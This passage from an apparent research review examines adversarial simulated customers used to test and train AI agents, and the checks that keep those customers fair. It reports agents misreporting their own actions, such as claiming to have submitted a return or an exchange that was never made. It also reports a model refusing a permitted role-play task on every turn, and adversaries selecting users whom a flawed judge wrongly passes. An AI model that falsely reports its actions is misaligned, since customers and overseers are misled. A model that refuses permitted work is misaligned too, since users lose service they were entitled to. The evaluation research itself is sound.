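| Goal-seeking | 0.787 | 0.928 | 0.812 |
| Information coverage | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.525 |
| Overall validity | 0.679 | 0.840 | 0.839 |

Agreement was weakest on information coverage, even between the two human annotators. The published rates imply that the judge found missing information in 13 conversations, and that the first annotator agreed on three of them and the second on eight. Neither annotator found an omission that the judge had missed. Sharma and colleagues regard excessive strictness as the safer kind of error, because an overly strict judge discards some fair conversations but lets few unfair ones through. But the sample contained so few real omissions that the check provides little evidence of how often the judge would miss one.

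By the same calculation, the judge passed 51 conversations as valid overall, of which the first annotator considered five invalid and the second three. Such errors could be more common among the users that the search selects, because a conversation the judge wrongly passes can earn the adversary a high score.

Naturalness may be the judgement most open to exploitation. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user with several versions of a naturalness reward. When a language model supplied the reward, at most 24.5% of the user's conversations were classified as real by at least one of three trained detectors. Without the naturalness reward, 42.0% were. StressSim's search is much shorter than a training run, so it probably optimises less strongly against its judge.

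### Tactics at the edge of the goal

Sharma and colleagues sorted the tactics in the winning instructions into eight families. The table lists the five most relevant to fairness, each with a condition that would keep it fair. An instruction can use several tactics.

| Tactic | Share on MultiWOZ | Share on τ-bench | Fair as long as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing facts in stages | 48% | 34% | The agent can get each fact before it needs it |
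| Referring back to earlier details without repeating them | 50% | 0% | The reference has only one meaning |
| Combining several items or actions | 0% | 18% | The user lists them all when asked |
| Changing or withholding intent at the point of consent | 6% | 14% | The user finally agrees to something the validator accepts |
| Making an early action block a later one | 0% | 8% | The agent can learn of the later request first |

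A simulated user can withhold consent without making success impossible, and this can be a good test of whether the agent waits for a yes. *τ²-Bench* has a shop task in which a customer asks to return an office chair, then hesitates and asks for an exchange instead. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) compares two agents on this task. One submitted the return before the customer had confirmed it, which blocked the exchange, while the other waited and completed the exchange. The change of mind is part of the task, and an agent can handle it by following the confirmation rule.

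The tactic becomes unfair if the customer never agrees, or agrees to something the validator will reject. The first case should fail the progressive judgement, on which the judge and both annotators agreed well. The second is easier to miss and may have occurred in StressSim's own version of the office-chair task.

In the printed transcript, the customer, Mei Davis, first asks to return her broken blue chair, then to exchange it for the same item. The agent, GPT-5.4 nano, replies that an exchange requires a different option and offers a list. Mei picks a black chair and confirms it, but the agent submits an exchange for the same blue chair, then tells her it has requested the black one. Sharma and colleagues present this as an agent failure, and the agent did mislead the customer. But if the validator expects the same chair, Mei departed from her goal when she chose the black one, and an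 agent that did exactly what she confirmed would also have failed.

Revealing facts in stages is a greater risk overall. It is among the most common tactics on both benchmarks, and the main safeguard is information coverage, which agrees least with human judgements and sets no deadline for revealing the facts. The last tactic in the table depends on the same safeguard. Yusuf's exchange works this way, and it is fair because he would answer a question about the thermostat. If he denied having another request until the first exchange had gone through, coverage would still be complete, and only the behavioural judgements could detect the problem.

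### Difficult users written by hand

Shim and colleagues avoid an open-ended search. They start with a cooperative user and add one of four behaviours to its messages:

- The user asks for something that no tool can provide.
- It makes small talk and complains if the agent ignores it.
- It loses its temper when the agent fails or takes too long.
- It sends very short messages, or cuts them off partway through.

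A language model divides the hidden goal into facts, and a tracker records which ones the user has conveyed. If a message is cut off, the tracker marks the missing part as unsent, so the user must give it again. If the user tries to leave before conveying every fact, another module adds all the remaining ones to the message. A final check removes the goodbye if the agent still has to act or get confirmation. Otherwise, a customer who says "Yes, please go ahead" and hangs up would leave the agent no turn to make the booking.

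These rules prevent most omissions, but the user can still mention a fact too late. If Yusuf tries to hang up after the keyboard exchange, the software will make him mention the thermostat, but by then the agent can no longer exchange it. The rule should therefore also apply before any action the agent can't undo.

The resulting users are harder for agents than cooperative ones, though the effect varies by agent. Small talk lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to the cooperative user across five agents and two benchmarks. Most single behaviours had little effect on GPT-4.1 mini, but combinations affected it more. On τ-bench, its success rate fell from 45.5% with the cooperative user to 33.8% with one who was impatient and made small talk. That user conveyed everything at the first attempt in 97.7% of conversations.

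Such users can also improve training. Shim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on successful MultiWOZ conversations. When these included only cooperative users, the model's success rate averaged 78.8% across the cooperative user and the four difficult ones. Adding conversations with the difficult users raised the average to 86.9% and the success rate with users who asked for unavailable services from 61.2% to 85.7%.

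The hand-written users were valid much less often in Sharma and colleagues' tests. In the shop, the user who makes small talk was valid at the first attempt in only 50–66% of conversations. This is probably partly because the two groups measured different things. Shim and colleagues check only whether the user conveyed every fact, while Sharma and colleagues also apply the five behavioural judgements, which a talkative, complaining customer could easily fail. The two groups also used different language models to play the user.

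### Disclosure by rule

The strictest way to make a simulated user answer is to have fixed rules, rather than the language model, decide whether it answers, as Cai and colleagues do. The settings of their rule-based user determine how closely a question must match a stored fact, how many facts one reply may contain, and how often the user volunteers information. An adversary that could change only the user's tone could not make it withhold an answer.

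Holding the simulated user to its goal makes it less varied. Cai and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter agents on ColBench, in which the agent asks a simulated colleague about an incomplete specification and then writes a Python function. They compared three kinds of user in training and tested all the agents with a language-model user. The ± figures are standard deviations over three evaluations.

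| User in training | Average share of tests passed | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.284 ± 0.046 | 0.200 ± 0.044 |
| Rule-based | 0.229 ± 0.004 | 0.177 ± 0.012 |
| Half of each | 0.294 ± 0.019 | 0.213 ± 0.032 |

The mixture's advantage over the language model is well within the noise. Rules alone did worst, possibly because the agent had never practised with freely worded replies. Cai and colleagues suggest that the mixture keeps some variety while giving more controlled feedback. None of these users was adversarial, so the experiment compares ways of disclosing facts and doesn't test whether the rules would restrain an adversarial user.

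Rules can also fail unexpectedly. The faulty counter deadlocked episodes, and other faults let the user reveal too much. When the user could reveal three facts per reply instead of one, it disclosed the reference solution. A cap on the number of disclosures did not count facts the user had already revealed, and a filter meant to hide the form of the function's output targeted the wrong category of fact. When the user volunteered information more often, one measure of success rose, but the agent's rate of asking questions fell from 40% to 26%.

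A fault in the rules affects every conversation that triggers it, so it can do more damage than a language model's occasional error. It is also easier to reproduce and fix. A developer can ask the simulated user every required question in several phrasings and check that it gives the right fact each time.

### Penalties, rejection and built-in rules

A penalty on the adversary's score steers it away from unfair behaviour while letting it explore freely, but the invalid conversations it tries still take place. If those conversations also train the agent, the penalty does not protect the agent. GRPO would still reward an agent that exchanged Yusuf's items without his consent.

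Rejection keeps such conversations out of both the training data and the test score, but it can distort what remains. Shim and colleagues rerun a conversation until the user has conveyed every fact. Their checker flagged 37 of 1,230 conversations, which they then examined. In 18, the checker had missed a fact because the user worded it differently, for example by saying "Wi-Fi" for "internet". In another ten, the user had left out an instruction for a situation that never arose, such as which flight to book if the first choice was unavailable. Rerunning those ten discards conversations in which the agent may have booked the first choice without trouble. This affects under 1% of conversations here, but the share could be larger for tasks with many fallbacks.

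The agent can also cause the behaviour that invalidates a conversation. In another StressSim transcript, Kimi told a customer named Isabella Johansson that it had submitted her return, although it had never called the tool. She then asked about the return label in four consecutive messages. A strict judge might reject this conversation because she repeats herself, which would remove Kimi's failure from its score. To limit this distortion, a developer can judge the user only up to the agent's first serious mistake, or report how many rejected conversations the agent had already failed.

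Built-in rules prevent unfair behaviour by the simulated user before it reaches the agent. *EgoBench* (2026) tests tool-using agents with a first-person view. Dividing the simulated user's work among several models raised the share of conversations in which every turn passed its checks from 89.35% to 97.72%.

A developer can also train the simulated user to behave well. Gul and colleagues reward their simulated user for conveying the facts, sounding natural and ending the conversation at the right time. When they removed the reward for ending, the share of conversations that the user explicitly ended fell from 82.8% to 32.6%. Even with all the rewards, on tasks with seven facts the user conveyed only 79.4% of them on average. In a customer-service task, a single missing fact could make success impossible, so a trained user still needs a coverage check.

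The safest way to simulate an adversarial Yusuf would be to give each method the tasks it does well. Code would store his facts, release each one when the agent asks for it, and make him confirm any exchange that matches his goal. The adversary could choose his mood, his wording and the order in which he volunteers information. A judge would reject conversations in which his manner made his answers unintelligible, because the code can't detect that.

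## How much unfairness gets through, and what the checks cost

None of the five constraints stops every kind of unfair user. The table covers the six faults from the exchange case and two more, a user who helps only one agent and a user who behaves unlike any real customer. "Partly" means the constraint works only under certain conditions. The last column assumes a judge that makes no mistakes.

| What the user does | Two-agent regret | Hint-based regret | Reference agent | Verified solution | Rules and a judge |
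|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives a needed fact | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Contradicts itself | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Changes the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asks for something no tool can do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuses to confirm | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Ends the conversation early | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
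| Helps only one agent | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Behaves like no real customer | No | No | No | No | Partly |

Both forms of regret and the reference test use an agent's success as evidence that a simulated user is fair, but an agent can also succeed by luck or by breaking the policy, which explains most of the "Partly" entries. Regret can account for lucky guesses if it compares average scores and neither the antagonist nor the hint reveals the goal. A reference test that requires only one success still admits nearly all simulated users who make the agent guess between two options, along with any who hang up only half the time.

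A verified solution and a judge each catch problems the other misses. If a customer politely and consistently asks to swap a keyboard for headphones, a judge has no reason to reject the conversation, but trying to run a solution immediately shows that the swap can't be made. Running a solution doesn't show how the customer will talk, which the judge can check.

Favouritism is hard to catch with any of these checks. Zhou and colleagues, in their study of sabotaged simulated users, told some users to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but all four evaluation methods from earlier studies missed it. A judge who reads one conversation at a time may object if the user stonewalls the learner, but probably won't if the user is more forthcoming with the antagonist.

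### Solvable but unlike any customer

Suppose Yusuf answers questions only in riddles. When the agent tells him the RGB keyboard is out of stock, he says he will take "the one that keeps the night as it finds it". He means the keyboard with no backlight, and he agrees when the agent offers it.

This customer passes almost every check, even though training with him makes an agent better at riddles, which is of little use in a shop. If the antagonist solves his riddles 80% of the time and the learner 30%, the adversary's regret is 0.50, the same as for the customer who is slow to say what he wants. A hint to think about how each keyboard is lit would help the learner without giving away the answer. A good reference agent will succeed with him, his stored exchange call runs, and he has conveyed every fact. Only a judgement of naturalness counts against him.

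An adversary may well move toward puzzles, because two language models can differ more on them than on ordinary service. To prevent this, a developer could restrict the adversary to behaviour that researchers have observed in people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 difficult behaviours, which a language model identified from 2,155 conversations with AI assistants in which people had also reported their private thoughts.

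However, real behaviour isn't always fair. The most common item on the list, at 40.7% of instances, was judging the assistant by a standard the person had never stated. Adding or tightening requirements partway through made up 13.4%, and refusing to answer a clarifying question, or answering only part of it, made up 11.1%. A simulated customer who did any of these things could make a task impossible.

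Training a simulator to show such behaviour can also exaggerate it. Phan and colleagues rewarded theirs with

(2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

where e measures how clearly the assigned behaviour appears, p its timing, n naturalness and c consistency with the task. Each score runs from 0 to 1. A conversation with full marks on the first three and none for consistency still earns 0.9, so the reward does little to hold the user to its task. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee that the user respected every constraint.

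In one example, a customer called Aarav Anderson wants a cheaper desk lamp and is reluctant to share personal information unless necessary. The person who played him asked why the agent needed his name and postcode, then gave them. The 9-billion-parameter simulator kept refusing to identify itself and eventually asked for a transfer. The shop's policy requires identification, so no agent could have changed the order.

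More realistic simulated users can also cause more failures. In *CUEing User Simulators*, one method of writing personas made a Gemini model's conversations much harder for a judge to tell from human ones. But with those personas, the share of failures caused by the simulated user differed from the share caused by human users by 0.67, compared with 0.12 for the same model without a persona.

### How often ordinary simulated users go wrong

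No published study measures how much unfairness gets past each of the five constraints. The closest evidence comes from simulated users that were not optimised to make an agent fail. Such optimisation would favour whatever faults the checks miss, so the rates below are probably too low for adversarial users.

#### Successes with a faulty user

*UserProxyBench* tested seven simulated users with the same GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks. Changing only the user moved the agent's success rate in the shop from 59% to 89%. Users strayed from their goal in 134 cases, and this cut the pass rate by about 0.5. They gave information away too early in 480 cases, which barely changed the pass rate. In successful conversations, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls when users disclosed too much.

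A constraint that relies on the validator will thus tend to catch users who abandon their goal and miss those who say too much. Early disclosure can do harm even though the adversary has no reason to help the learner, because the adversary gains when the user gives the antagonist the answer. A reference agent could also pass its test because the user volunteers a fact to it and later withholds that fact from the learner.

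In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulated user had broken its instructions in some way. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures. It calls a success "illusory" if the simulated user violated any of the paper's behavioural criteria. With five existing methods of simulating users, 48.1–60.6% of successes were illusory, compared with 33.6% with the paper's own method. The violation need not have caused the success, so even a badly formatted message from the user would make a success illusory. The two studies also used different agents and criteria, so their percentages are hard to compare.

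A single success is weaker evidence of solvability than it looks, because the simulated user may have broken its instructions in that conversation. If a reference agent's successes resembled those in *ARGUS*, a test that required only one success would often admit a user on this faulty evidence. A developer can reduce this risk by counting a success only if a judge also passes the user's behaviour.

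#### Faults that remain when the user tracks its goal

*ARGUS* also provides some evidence on how well rules hold a user to its goal. Its simulator keeps a stack of things the user still has to do, much like StressSim's goal ledger. Before each message, a language model adds, removes or changes items, or leaves the stack alone. A second call then writes the message. In the shop, the error rates were:

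| Fault | Five existing methods | With the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint in its instructions | 39.3–46.6% | 21.7% |
| Left part of its goal unfinished | 18.3–21.0% | 10.6% |
| Ended the conversation too early | 8.2–11.8% | 6.4% |

The stack roughly halved the first two faults, but about one conversation in ten still left part of the goal unfinished. The same Qwen model was both the agent and the judge, so the exact rates may differ for other models.

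Judges miss some faults too. In phone support, the software records whether the customer carried out its share of the steps. *UserProxyBench* found 54 conversations in which the customer left out a required step. In 23 of them, the judge passed the customer on every criterion. Some of these customers may have done nothing wrong, because the agent might never have asked for the step. But in 20 of the 54 conversations, the judge applied a criterion directly relevant to the missing step and still passed the customer.

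#### A user that refused to play

Phan and colleagues describe a more extreme failure. In one of their tests, an agent earns a reward if it shifts a simulated person's opinion. Claude Opus 5, playing the person, refused the role on all 672 turns. The software replaced each refusal with a stock sentence about not understanding the argument and left the opinion unchanged, so all five agents scored zero. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the role when given identical input.

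This happened in evaluation, so no agent learned from it. In training, a minimax adversary would have earned a perfect score for it, but two-agent regret would have been zero, and a reference test would have rejected the user. Constraints that rely on the validator handle a total breakdown well. But they don't identify the cause, so the developer might mistake a faulty simulator for a task that is too hard.

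#### When the validator and the customer disagree

All of this assumes that the validator scores success correctly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues asked people who had played τ-bench customers whether the agent had completed their task, and compared their answers with the validator's reward in 495 conversations. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the validator failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it passed. The association between the two judgements was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.168 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

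The validator wasn't necessarily wrong in all these cases. A customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record, and some of the tasks in the original τ-bench have known faults. But errors in the validator directly affect regret and the reference test. Fair users will look impossible if it rejects outcomes that would satisfy the customer, and if it accepts bad outcomes, the antagonist or the reference agent can make an unfair user look solvable. A verified solution doesn't help when it shares a mistake with the validator, so a developer should have people review a sample of both the conversations the validator accepted and those it rejected.

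### Counting conversations

A check that takes k conversations per candidate user and admits a share α of candidates requires k/α conversations per admitted user. The filter in *Endless Terminals* made 16 attempts at each task and kept about half of the tasks, so each admitted task took about 32 attempts.

Two-agent regret roughly doubles the amount of play, because the antagonist needs about as many conversations as the learner. The developer also has to train the antagonist. SPADE adds less play, with 16 hinted plays for every 64 unhinted ones in its text games (25%) and for every 128 in its tool-use tasks (12.5%).

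Verifying a solution requires running some tool calls but no conversations, though the developer may have to discard many drafts. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, 5.2% of the tasks a small model drafted passed every check, or about one in 19.

StressSim's search uses 20 conversations per task. The researchers then collected five valid conversations for the test, with up to 15 retries. If 90% are valid at the first attempt, those five take about 5.6 attempts, which brings the total to nearly 26 conversations per task. Most of these go towards finding a difficult user rather than checking that the user is fair. In training, the developer would have to repeat the search as the learner improved. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol showed that tactics that defeat one agent may not work on another.

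Rules add model calls within each conversation. StressSim makes three calls for every message the user sends, plus two for the judge at the end. Training can reduce the computation needed. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use their goal stack, and it scored 85.8 out of 100 for its behaviour in the shop. With an ordinary prompt, a model of that size scored 50.3 and a 235-billion-parameter model scored 73.1.

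A cheaper simulated user can be more faithful than an expensive one. In *UserProxyBench*, Gemma 31B followed all its instructions 85% of the time at $0.0175 per conversation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 78% of the time at $0.184. For 1,000 tasks with 64 conversations each, Gemma's side of the conversation would cost about $1,100, plus the cost of the agent and the judge.

### A budget for 1,000 candidate users

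To compare the constraints, suppose an adversary proposes 1,000 customers:

- 700 are fair, and a competent agent satisfies them half the time.
- 100 are fair but very hard, and the reference agent satisfies them 5% of the time.
- 50 want something no tool can do.
- 100 always block the agent, by hanging up or never confirming.
- 50 never say which of two items they want, so an agent satisfies them half the time by guessing.

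The learner has eight training conversations with each customer. The reference agent obeys the policy and makes up to 16 attempts, and a customer passes if any attempt succeeds. The judge reads one trial conversation per customer. It rejects 10% of fair customers and 90% of those who block the agent or withhold their choice. It rejects only 10% of those who want something impossible, because they talk like fair customers.

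| Check | Added conversations | Fair users kept | Unfair users kept | Added per user kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent regret | 8,000 | 800 | 200 | 8.0 |
| Hint-based regret, with 25% more play | 2,000 | 800 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Reference agent, always 16 attempts | 16,000 | 756 | 50 | 19.9 |
| Reference agent, stopping at the first success | 5,020 | 756 | 50 | 6.2 |
| Verified solution | 0 | 800 | 150 | 0 |
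| Judge | 1,000 | 720 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Verified solution, then judge | 950 | 720 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Verified solution, judge, then reference agent with stopping | 3,388 | 680 | 5 | 4.9 |

All 200 unfair users get through the regret constraint because it doesn't reject anyone. It withholds the adversary's reward for them, so the benefit comes in later batches, when the adversary should propose fewer unfair users. The other checks reject users from the current batch, but they don't train the adversary to propose fairer ones unless the developer also penalises it for rejected users.

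Running the stored solutions first removes the 50 impossible requests before any conversations are used on them. The judge then removes most of the customers who block the agent or stay silent. Together these checks use 950 conversations and leave 2% unfair users. Stopping at the first success also reduces the number of conversations in the reference test by more than two-thirds. Almost half of the remaining conversations are with customers whom no agent could satisfy, because each of them uses up all 16 attempts.

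The result depends heavily on the judge. In *UserProxyBench*, about 40% of conversations with a missing step passed every criterion. If the judge missed 40% of the customers who block the agent or stay silent, 60 unfair users would get through the first two checks instead of 15. The reference test would then remove 40 of them, which would make it much more worthwhile.

### What the checks discard

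Every check that rejects users will reject some fair ones. In the budget, the reference test alone discards 44 of the 100 very hard customers. With 64 attempts per customer, it would still discard about four, and it would need four times as many attempts to reject each impossible customer. The test disproportionately discards the hard fair customers, whom an adversary is supposed to find.

#### A ceiling on difficulty

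A reference agent also limits how hard training can become. Early on, it may succeed with many users with whom the learner fails. As the learner catches up, fewer of these users remain, and the test rejects most users who would still challenge the learner. Two-agent regret has a similar limit, because the adversary gets no reward for a user whom the antagonist can't satisfy.

When a program builds the task and its solution together, the verified solution sets no such ceiling, because no agent has to find it. A developer who relies on a reference agent can keep the rejected users and retest them when a stronger model becomes available, since some will turn out to have been solvable.

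#### What the judge considers normal

The judge's mistakes affect which customers the learner meets. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, GPT-5 checked how well people had played their roles and filled in the survey. One of the researchers had labelled 51 of these interactions by hand. GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 the researcher accepted and accepted two of the 11 the researcher rejected. All of these customers were people, so a requirement to resemble a person should not have excluded any of them.

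A stricter threshold can reject many conversations with real users. In their study of sabotaged users, Zhou and colleagues set each measure's threshold so that 5% of the flawed conversations would pass. When the flaw was a changed writing style, the best of the earlier methods kept only 28% of the conversations with real users, while their own measure of persona kept 68%.

#### Rare customers

Unusual but legitimate customers are especially at risk of being rejected. People are often abrupt: in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, 29% of human users' messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1% for a user simulated by GPT-4o. When an agent opened the wrong flight reservation, one person answered "No" and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". A judge that penalises repetition or expects complete sentences could reject this customer, although the agent was at fault.

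Suppose one fair customer in 100 is like this and the judge rejects half of them. The overall rejection rate rises by only half a percentage point, which a developer may not notice, but the learner gets half as much practice with such customers. *UserProxyBench* warns that even a simulator that follows its instructions faithfully may underrepresent dialects and accessibility needs. Filtering out unusual cases before training also weakens one of the main reasons for using an adversary. In the mouse experiments, regret-based training prevented the wrong goal from developing when 1% of the mazes were unusual.

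To find out whether this is happening, a developer can label customers by type before any check and compare rejection rates between the types. A person needs to look at any type with an unusually high rate, because it may contain a real fault, or the judge may be rejecting these customers only because of the way they talk.

### Should a developer accept some unfair users?

The strongest argument for accepting some unfair users is that removing them can take more conversations than it saves. In the budget, 15 unfair users remain among 735 after the verified solution and the judge. With eight training conversations each, they take up 120 of 5,880. Adding the reference test removes ten of them and saves 80 training conversations, but it requires 2,438 test conversations and also removes 40 fair users. If all eight conversations with an unfair user fail, GRPO gets no gradient from them, so little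 is lost beyond the compute.

Real customers are also sometimes impossible to serve. In *CUEing User Simulators*, the agent succeeded with people 61% of the time, counting all failures, whether caused by the agent, the user or the environment. A test with only fair users leaves out the failures that users cause, so it tends to give the agent a higher score. A company that wants to know how many of its customers will leave satisfied needs a score that includes those failures.

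Practice with uncooperative users may even help agents. Phan and colleagues trained an agent with their simulator, which had learned behaviours such as hiding its standards and dodging questions. Across eight environments and nine unfamiliar simulated users, the agent averaged 29.5 points, against 26.1 for one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They didn't train an agent with a version of the simulator that lacked the difficult behaviours, so the improvement may have come from other parts of the training. They also didn't test the agents with people.

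One argument against a reference test is that it isn't needed to remove unfair users who sometimes produce a reward, and these users do more damage than one who always hangs up at once. A customer who never confirms can teach the agent to act without consent. A customer who doesn't give enough information to decide between two options rewards a lucky guess. Checking successful conversations for policy breaches catches the first problem, and checking that the customer can supply all the information the agent needs catches the second.

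A small share of unfair users may also grow, because the budget assumes a fixed mix of customers, whereas an adversary learns which ones earn it reward. Suppose it tries 20 customers who block the agent, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That customer would look like the adversary's best result, because the agent failed completely in a conversation that the judge marked valid. An adversary that keeps its best result from many attempts will therefore select customers that the judge wrongly passed. Judging the selected customer again in several new conversations, preferably with a different model, makes this much less likely.

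In training, a developer can reasonably tolerate a few simulated users with whom every agent always fails, as long as their share doesn't grow. Users whom an agent can satisfy only by luck or by breaking the policy are worth removing, even if removing them has some drawbacks. In a test, the developer can keep both kinds, label them, and report the agent's score with and without them.
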